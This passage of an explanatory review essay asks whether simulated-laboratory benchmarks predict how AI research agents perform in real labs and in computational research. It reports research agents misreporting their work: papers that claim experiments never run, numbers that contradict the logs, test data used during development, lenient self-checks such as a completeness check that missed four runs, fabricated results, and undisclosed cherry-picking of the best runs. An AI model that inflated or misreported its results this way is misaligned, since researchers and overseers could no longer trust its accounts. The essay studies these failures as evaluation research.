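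| Battery-material films (SynAgent) | Planned and ran 18 experiments on automated equipment | Built the system and chose the problem | Found the best growth temperatures |
| Electrical measurements (FermiLink) | Planned, ran and analysed measurements for up to six days | Gave brief instructions | Measured an electronic property of MoS₂ |

The leukaemia result comes from an earlier test, which DeepLearning.AI describes in *AI co-scientist*. Experts chose which five drugs to test, so three hits out of five is not Co-Scientist's own success rate. Many drugs kill cells in a dish, so to show how much Co-Scientist contributed, the researchers would need to compare this result with the hit rate for drugs that experts chose without it, or for drugs picked at random from the same collection.

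*Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the cycle that simulated tests try to reproduce. Its system, SynAgent, grew thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery material, and kept a written account of how temperature affects the crystals. It tested conditions it expected to fail as well as ones it expected to succeed. It found an abrupt threshold for crystallisation and a narrow range, 650 to 690 °C, in which the films grew best.

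Claude Opus 5.5 often skipped this kind of severe test in TwinLab-Bench, but SynAgent's scaffold required it. The result therefore shows what an agent can do when its builders supply the method, and it comes from a single campaign.

In *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent*, Bauer, Whalen and colleagues (2026) let an agent operate instruments for electrical measurements at very low temperatures. The agent worked out how strongly an electron's spin is linked to its motion in single layers of MoS₂ and mapped the electronic phases of double layers. An agent can therefore keep a real measurement campaign going for days. The agents in Cai and colleagues' virtual instrument tests were poor at analysing their own measurements, but those tests used different models, scaffolds and tasks, so the two results don't contradict each other.

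FutureHouse's Robin proposed a drug for dry macular degeneration, an eye disease. Bisht and colleagues list this among the successes in which people still specified the problem, provided the data and set the criteria for success. A Nature Asia press release likewise describes Robin and Co-Scientist as built to assist researchers, not to replace them.

Fang, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI scientists, but that evidence for the whole loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is "still often anecdotal". That seems right. Teams are also more likely to publish successful campaigns than failed ones, so a list of confirmed findings can show that success is possible but not how common it is.

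Even a comparison with one human-written recipe is recent in some fields. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) surveyed earlier work on coating machines. It found no real campaign in which a language model wrote the machine's own recipe code and researchers then measured the coating's structure to compare it with a coating made from a human's recipe.

### What did A-Lab make?

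A paired study would also need physical results that people can trust, which can't be assumed, as the dispute over A-Lab shows. A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that mixes powders, bakes them and identifies the products. In 2023, its researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days without human help. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and that the journal later corrected the paper.

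The robots had mixed and baked the powders, but identifying the products was the weak point. A-Lab used X-ray diffraction, which records how a crystal scatters X-rays, and software compared the resulting pattern with the one expected for the target. Different crystals can give similar patterns. In 2024, a group that included the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop argued that many of the products were probably known compounds. These have the same atoms as the predicted "new" materials, but different metal atoms share the same positions at random instead of being arranged in a regular order.

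A simulator has no such problem, because the scorer can look up what the agent made. At the bench, somebody has to infer it, and errors in that step would make a simulator look like a worse predictor than it is. If r is the true correlation and the two sets of scores have reliabilities $R_s$ and $R_p$, a study can expect to observe about

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r\sqrt{R_s R_p}$$

If the true correlation between simulated and physical results were 0.7, and their reliabilities were 0.8 and 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.44. Repeating the physical experiments and confirming each product by a different method would raise the reliability of the physical results ($R_p$), but would also raise the cost.

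### How often do people have to step in?

A-Lab runs through the night, and Sisson reports that it now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container can stop it. The robots can't always restart by themselves, so the system alerts a graduate student, who can check the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem remotely.

The accounts of these systems describe what people did more fully than how often they did it. The number of interventions matters when comparing these results with simulations, because nobody steps in to help a simulated agent. Two agents that each finish ten campaigns have the same success rate, but they differ in ability if one worked unaided and the other needed 30 interventions.

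The kind of help matters at least as much. A student who clears a jam allows the experiment the system chose to continue. The experts who picked five leukaemia drugs from a list of 30 made a scientific decision, so they share the credit for any success that followed. A paired study should therefore count repairs and scientific decisions separately. If it reported only the total number of interventions, an agent that uses an unreliable robot could look less capable than one whose experiments were mostly designed by people.

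### Does practice in simulation carry over?

Simulated laboratories could also be used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the behaviour in its successful attempts more likely. This requires a quick and cheap way to tell success from failure. Bisht and colleagues point out that a proof assistant can check mathematics within seconds, whereas synthesising a material can take months and the result still needs interpretation. They recommend scientific simulations as a source of faster feedback.

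Some research skills probably transfer from simulated laboratories to real ones. An agent can learn in a simulator to run a control, change one variable at a time or keep part of its budget for a decisive test, and these habits work in any laboratory. But training rewards whatever raises the score, including habits that work only in the simulator. For example, the worlds in DiscoverPhysics contain no faulty instruments, so an agent that trains there could learn to treat every surprising reading as new physics. In a real laboratory, the instrument may be at fault. Wiemann and colleagues warn that gains on their benchmark may not extend to scientific discovery in general, and this is one reason to take that warning seriously.

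Gains don't always carry over even within one simulator, as the Chemistry tasks in DiscoveryWorld showed. Similarly, Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* reports that the custom software scientists built around earlier agents often transferred poorly to other agent systems, and even to later versions of the models it was built for.

An agent can also appear to succeed when it has not. *Agent-authored deposition recipes* mentions an agent that ran a simulated coating process and judged its own success. The process builds up a film one atomic layer at a time, and each pulse of gas has to cover the whole surface. The agent could settle on recipes that used too little gas to cover it, and training the agent on its own judgments would have reinforced the mistake.

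AI scientists may learn more from real failures than from simulated ones. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a machine-learning model on records that included unpublished failed attempts to make crystals. Its suggestions for new compounds worked more often than those of experienced chemists. The model was much simpler than a language-model agent, but it was trained and tested on real experiments. Builders could add similar records to a simulator so that some sensible requests fail for the same reasons they fail in practice.

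A transfer experiment could avoid part of the difficulty of comparing models. Researchers would take two copies of one model, train one in simulated laboratories and the other for just as long on unrelated tasks such as coding, then test both on the same problems in a real laboratory. Since the copies start out identical, a difference in their results would have to come from the type of training. The experiment would still be expensive. If simulated training raised the success rate from 50% to 65%, researchers would need to test each copy on about 170 physical problems to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

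### Three inferences from a simulated score

Readers of a benchmark need different evidence for each of three conclusions they might draw: that an agent that fails in a simulated laboratory will fail in a real one, that an agent that succeeds in simulation will succeed in a real one, and that the best agent in simulation will be the best in a real one.

It is reasonable to infer that an agent that fails in a simulated laboratory will also fail in a real one when the failure comes from a step that both require. An agent that never tests alternatives to its favourite explanation has no more reason to do so in a real laboratory, where there are more ways to be wrong. But simulated failures often have causes that would not exist in a real laboratory. Agents in ScienceWorld got lost between rooms, and gpt-oss-120b failed tasks with one scaffold that it solved with another. Invented physics also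 prevents agents from using their knowledge of published work, which was the main strength of the semiconductor recipes. The inference therefore has moderate support when someone has traced the failure to poor reasoning, but little support when the cause of a low score is unknown.

Success in a simulated laboratory shows that an agent could plan and interpret experiments under the simulator's conditions. Success in a real one also depends on how well the experiments are carried out. In Active Site's trial, only 41% of the beginners who had a workable cloning plan got the experiment to work. If an agent produced a workable plan 90% of the time and relied on similar beginners to carry it out, about 37% of attempts would succeed. With skilled technicians, the figure could be much higher.

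The confirmed findings show that AI systems can contribute to real discoveries, but they give less support than they seem to for the claim that success in simulation predicts success in a real laboratory. A system's discovery can support that claim only if the system also has a simulated score on a similar problem. We would also need to know how agents that failed in simulation performed in real laboratories.

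Of the inferences from simulated laboratories to real ones, the inference that models will rank in the same order has the weakest support. Even simulated tests rank models differently. GPT-6 Astra did much better than Claude Opus 5.5 on ACED, but Opus 5.5 was ahead in TwinLab-Bench, so one of these rankings will be wrong for any given laboratory. Very large gaps are probably a safer guide, because they are likely to reflect general ability. For models of similar strength, a laboratory would learn more by testing each one on a few problems that the laboratory has already solved but not published.

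## What do tests on real computational research add?

A simulated chemistry laboratory has to calculate what a reaction would have done. In machine learning and other computational fields, the experiment is itself a program, so a test environment can run the real experiment instead of predicting its result with an equation or a twin fitted to old records. For example, to test whether an agent's change makes a neural network more accurate, the environment trains the network and measures its accuracy.

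Test experiments are also usually much smaller than the ones developers care about, and a change that helps a small network may do nothing for a large one. A higher score isn't always a useful result. The environment usually supplies the research question, although choosing it is a large part of research.

In one 2026 benchmark, agents beat published methods in most of their attempts. In another from the same year, agents wrote 135 research papers, and none met the standard scientists had set.

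### A thousand papers as tasks

*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) describes Scientist World, a collection of 1,000 environments, each based on a recent AI paper. "Builder" agents reimplemented the paper's method, usually at a smaller scale, and ran it. They then wrote a task around it, with a metric to improve and rules about what must stay fixed. Other agents checked the result, and no person reviewed any of it.

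One environment is based on a paper about whether a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can train without a standard step called normalisation. The builders shrank the experiment to a small collection of photographs called ImageNet-50. An agent must raise accuracy without using a larger network or more data.

Lu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten of the environments. In "improve" mode, the agent starts with the code of the reproduced method, while in "innovate" mode it gets only the problem and has to design a replacement. On measurements they couldn't see while they worked, agents beat the reproduced method in 84% of attempts to improve it and 74% of attempts to replace it.

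To compare models across papers, Lu and colleagues use a score called Frontier-Normalized Improvement (FNI):

$$\mathrm{FNI}=100\sum_c\frac{w_c\,\delta_c}{\sigma_c\,b}$$

Here $\delta_c$ is the agent's gain over the reproduced method on metric c, and $w_c$ is the metric's weight. For a fixed group of reference models, $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of their gains on the metric, and b is the average size of their scores on the paper.

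Suppose a task has two equally weighted metrics. An agent gains 3 points on the first, where $\sigma_c$ is 2, and loses 1 point on the second, where $\sigma_c$ is 4. The sum is 0.5 × 3/2 − 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.625. If b is 0.5, the FNI is 125, a quarter higher than a typical reference model's score.

An FNI above zero means the agent beat the reproduced method, but the gain may be too small to matter. If the reference models all improved a paper's accuracy by around a tenth of a point, an agent that did the same would score about 100.

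### What counts as beating a paper?

Lu and colleagues write that agents can "surpass the human researchers" 74% of the time, but the agents were competing with copies of the researchers' methods made by other agents, often at a reduced scale. The agents that made the copies used a median of 0.4 GPU-hours (hours on one AI chip) per paper, while a competing agent could use up to 30.

The copies may also be worse than the originals. The automatic check accepts a copy if its main result is within a factor of two of the paper's and, for results on a scale from 0 to 1, also within 0.3 of it. If a method has 82% accuracy in the paper, a copy with 53% could pass.

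Luck can also produce wins, because training the same network twice gives slightly different results. An agent runs 25 experiments in an average attempt. If it tried 25 variants that were all exactly as good as the original, the best of them would still score higher than the original 25 times out of 26. The hidden measurements reduce this problem but may not remove it, since they can be made on the same trained network, and a lucky training run would look good on both sets.

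Luck is unlikely to explain most of the wins, though. Agents that started with no method still won 74% of the time, and a poor design would usually lose by more than chance could make up. If agents were winning by trying many variants and keeping the luckiest, attempts with more computing time or more turns should have scored higher, but they did not.

The sample of ten tasks is a more serious limit. If the share of wins varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, for example, ten randomly chosen tasks would estimate the average only to within about 18 points either way, however many models attempted them. Lu and colleagues also picked the ten from the cheaper environments, after choosing the 1,000 papers for low cost and a measurable result. The 74% therefore describes cheap optimisation problems and is weak evidence about the rest of AI research.

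The newest models may also have been trained on the papers, which all date from January 2025 to March 2026. A model could reproduce a paper's method, or a later method that improves on it, from its training data.

### Follow-up papers on open problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions that nobody had answered. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. One project is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The scientists also wrote down the conditions a good follow-up paper must meet, and an AI agent drafted the detailed version for them to correct.

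Nine agents attempted every project. They received the original paper, its code and data, and all the conditions. They had no time limit, and six projects came with eight powerful GPUs. Each agent had to submit a paper, its code and the logs of its experiments.

A paper had to pass an integrity check, include everything the task required and meet the scientist's criteria for success. None of the 135 submissions did all of this, and 114 failed the integrity check, which looks for these problems:

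| Problem | Submissions affected |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never did | 68 |
| The agent used test data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports results for the baseline method | 15 |
| The code contains fixed values that the paper presents as computed results | 2 |

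GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58 of them. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched the set. It then based its completeness check on that program instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent relied on it from then on.

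### Did the agents make up their results?

Most of the failed integrity checks look more like careless reporting than fraud. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 211 reported results from 18 of the submissions back to the agents' files. Of the 53 results without proper support, 47 used a number that was in the files but referred to something else, and six had no source. One paper gave 1.57 as a measure of a quantum circuit's overhead, but the matching number in the files was a running time in seconds.

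A misplaced number can mislead a reader as badly as an invented one, and it's harder to catch. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would accept about nine in ten unsupported numbers.

The count of 114 failed papers also depends on the judge, GPT-6 Astra. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Claude Opus 5.5 passed seven of the 24 papers that GPT-6 Astra had failed. If the same share held for all 114, about 80 would still fail. Both judges rated the OpenAI agents' papers cleanest, so GPT-6 Astra's high score probably doesn't come from favouring its own work.

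The requirement to meet every condition is very strict. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' counts imply that an average submission faces about 18 integrity criteria and about 61 others. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the others. If the criteria were independent, an agent with that rate would meet all 61 about once in 50,000 attempts, and an agent that met 99% would do so 54% of the time. A result of zero therefore doesn't distinguish a paper that narrowly failed from one that failed badly.

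Even if papers had needed to meet 90% of the scientists' success criteria instead of all of them, only 12 of the 135 would have succeeded, four of them by GPT-6 Astra. The scientists also read papers by three of the agents, without knowing which agent had written each one. The automatic grading agreed with all 41 of their judgements on whether a paper had met its goal, but with only about two-thirds of their criticisms of scientific quality.

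### How both results can be true

Both benchmarks included GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so weaker models can't be the only reason for the gap. The benchmarks differ mainly in what an agent has to do to succeed.

In Scientist World, the builders have already decided what to measure, and a program measures it. The agent only has to raise that number. About half of the projects in Into the Unknown have no such number. In those projects, the agent has to work out which experiments would answer the question, run them all, and describe them accurately.

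In one project, GPT-5.6 Sol had to improve a method for calculating the forces between atoms. Its version beat the original when trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest, but did worse when fitted to the full dataset and on all three of the other metals the agent tried. It would have counted as an improvement on a benchmark that used only the 80% test. The agent acknowledged the shortfalls but still wrote the paper.

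Agents also report false results in Scientist World. Lu and colleagues had to remove fabricated results from the agents' written reasoning before training a model on it. The fabrications didn't affect the benchmark scores, because the environment runs the agent's method itself and doesn't rely on the agent's account of it.

The two results are therefore consistent. Agents are good at improving a score that someone else has defined and a program checks, but they are much less reliable when they have to decide what would count as an answer and then report honestly whether they found one.

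### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics shows what agents can achieve when their work can be checked easily and with certainty. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and most results took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

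The model thus made progress on about 9% of the problems. As a benchmark score that would look poor, but as a list of new results it is extraordinary. The difference lies in whether anyone can pick out the successes. If a share p of answers is correct, and a check accepts all of these plus a fraction f of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{share of accepted answers that are correct}=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

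With p = 0.093, if a check accepts 10% of the wrong answers, only about half of the answers it accepts are correct. That share rises to 91% if the check accepts 1% of the wrong answers, and to 100% if it accepts none.

A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, comes very close to that ideal. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that is usually far less work than checking the proof. By contrast, the two judges of the follow-up papers disagreed about the integrity of eight out of 30.

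Some mathematics is harder to check. About 45% of the October manuscripts came with proof code, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. The rest need expert readers. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers an earlier set of research-level problems, that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review".

| Result | How to check it | What the check leaves open |
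|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Run the proof assistant | Whether the statement matches the problem and whether it matters |
| Higher accuracy in a small training run | Repeat the training several times | Whether the gain holds for larger networks |
| Explanation of why a method works | Run experiments that could prove it wrong | Explanations that nobody has tested |

### Why a modest score doesn't rule out a major discovery

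A benchmark score is usually an average, but pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, matters more when a program can easily discard the failures. An agent that fails nine times in ten can then still be very productive.

An internal version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science in the summer of 2026. It then wrote a Lean proof for each, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The released GPT-6 Astra, however, passed only 43% of the simulated worlds in ACED, the test about malfunctioning production systems, and met all the conditions in none of its 15 follow-up papers. Based on those two scores alone, a forecaster might have doubted that such a model could solve problems that specialists had failed to solve for years.

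For the same reason, a discovery is limited evidence of reliability. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve before announcing the ten. Without that number, nobody can calculate a success rate. The October release is more informative because it included a success rate.

Generating many candidates and keeping the best is less likely to produce discoveries in laboratory sciences, because each candidate needs physical confirmation. When an experiment takes weeks, testing ten ideas for every good one is impractical, so the agent's judgement about which to try matters much more. Low scores in virtual laboratories are therefore a better guide to how well agents will do research in these fields than in mathematics.

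### What Anthropic measures inside the company

AI research falls between these cases because a program can measure whether a small model has improved, but not whether an idea will still work in the next large model. AI developers provide the most direct evidence of how much of this research AI already does.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate covers real projects at full scale, which no benchmark does, but it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and outsiders can't repeat it.

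Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it sped up research. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have gone 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be higher, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, since people have to supervise Claude. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast.

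Anthropic has also tested how well Claude chooses the next step in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* instead says that Claude saw each session up to the point just before a researcher took a wrong turn, and that it picked a better step 64% of the time. If so, Claude was compared with choices that had turned out badly, and the result doesn't show that it has better judgement than researchers in general.

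Choosing the question seems to have remained mostly human work, at least until the summer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically decided what to do and Claude decided how. According to BeInCrypto, Anthropic also cautioned that Claude had not yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most.

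### Virtual laboratories and the automation of AI research

A virtual-laboratory score can't show how much of AI research could be taken over by agents, or how quickly. The tests include no large training runs, and the agent doesn't choose the problem. They also don't measure how much the shortage of chips or the time people spend on supervision would slow the research down.

A simulated laboratory can test an agent's reasoning against a known truth, which a company's internal figures can't do. A researcher whose training run has gone wrong has to test rival explanations, much as an agent does in TwinLab-Bench, where Claude Opus 5.5 often settled on an explanation without testing it. If it did the same inside a company, the company could still count a wrong conclusion as work that Claude had led.

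Studies of agents on AI research have found similar faults. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset, with little or no mention of the selection. Once the researchers removed the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. In another study, agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. They handled the engineering well but made little scientific progress, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

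How much these faults would slow AI research depends on the resources each experiment needs. With small models, an agent can make up for poor judgement by running hundreds of trials and using a program to compare them. Lu and colleagues used such results to train Qwen3-8B, a small model, to propose better ideas. When GPT-5.6 Sol carried out Qwen3-8B's ideas on ten new papers, the median FNI rose from 41 before training to 106 after, though only one idea per paper was tested at each stage.

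The largest training runs are more like the greenhouse crops in SlowLab, because a company can afford only a few and can't easily undo a bad choice. Virtual laboratories with tight experimental budgets test the kind of judgement these runs require. A low score is therefore a better reason to doubt an agent's ability in this part of AI research than in work it can repeat cheaply.
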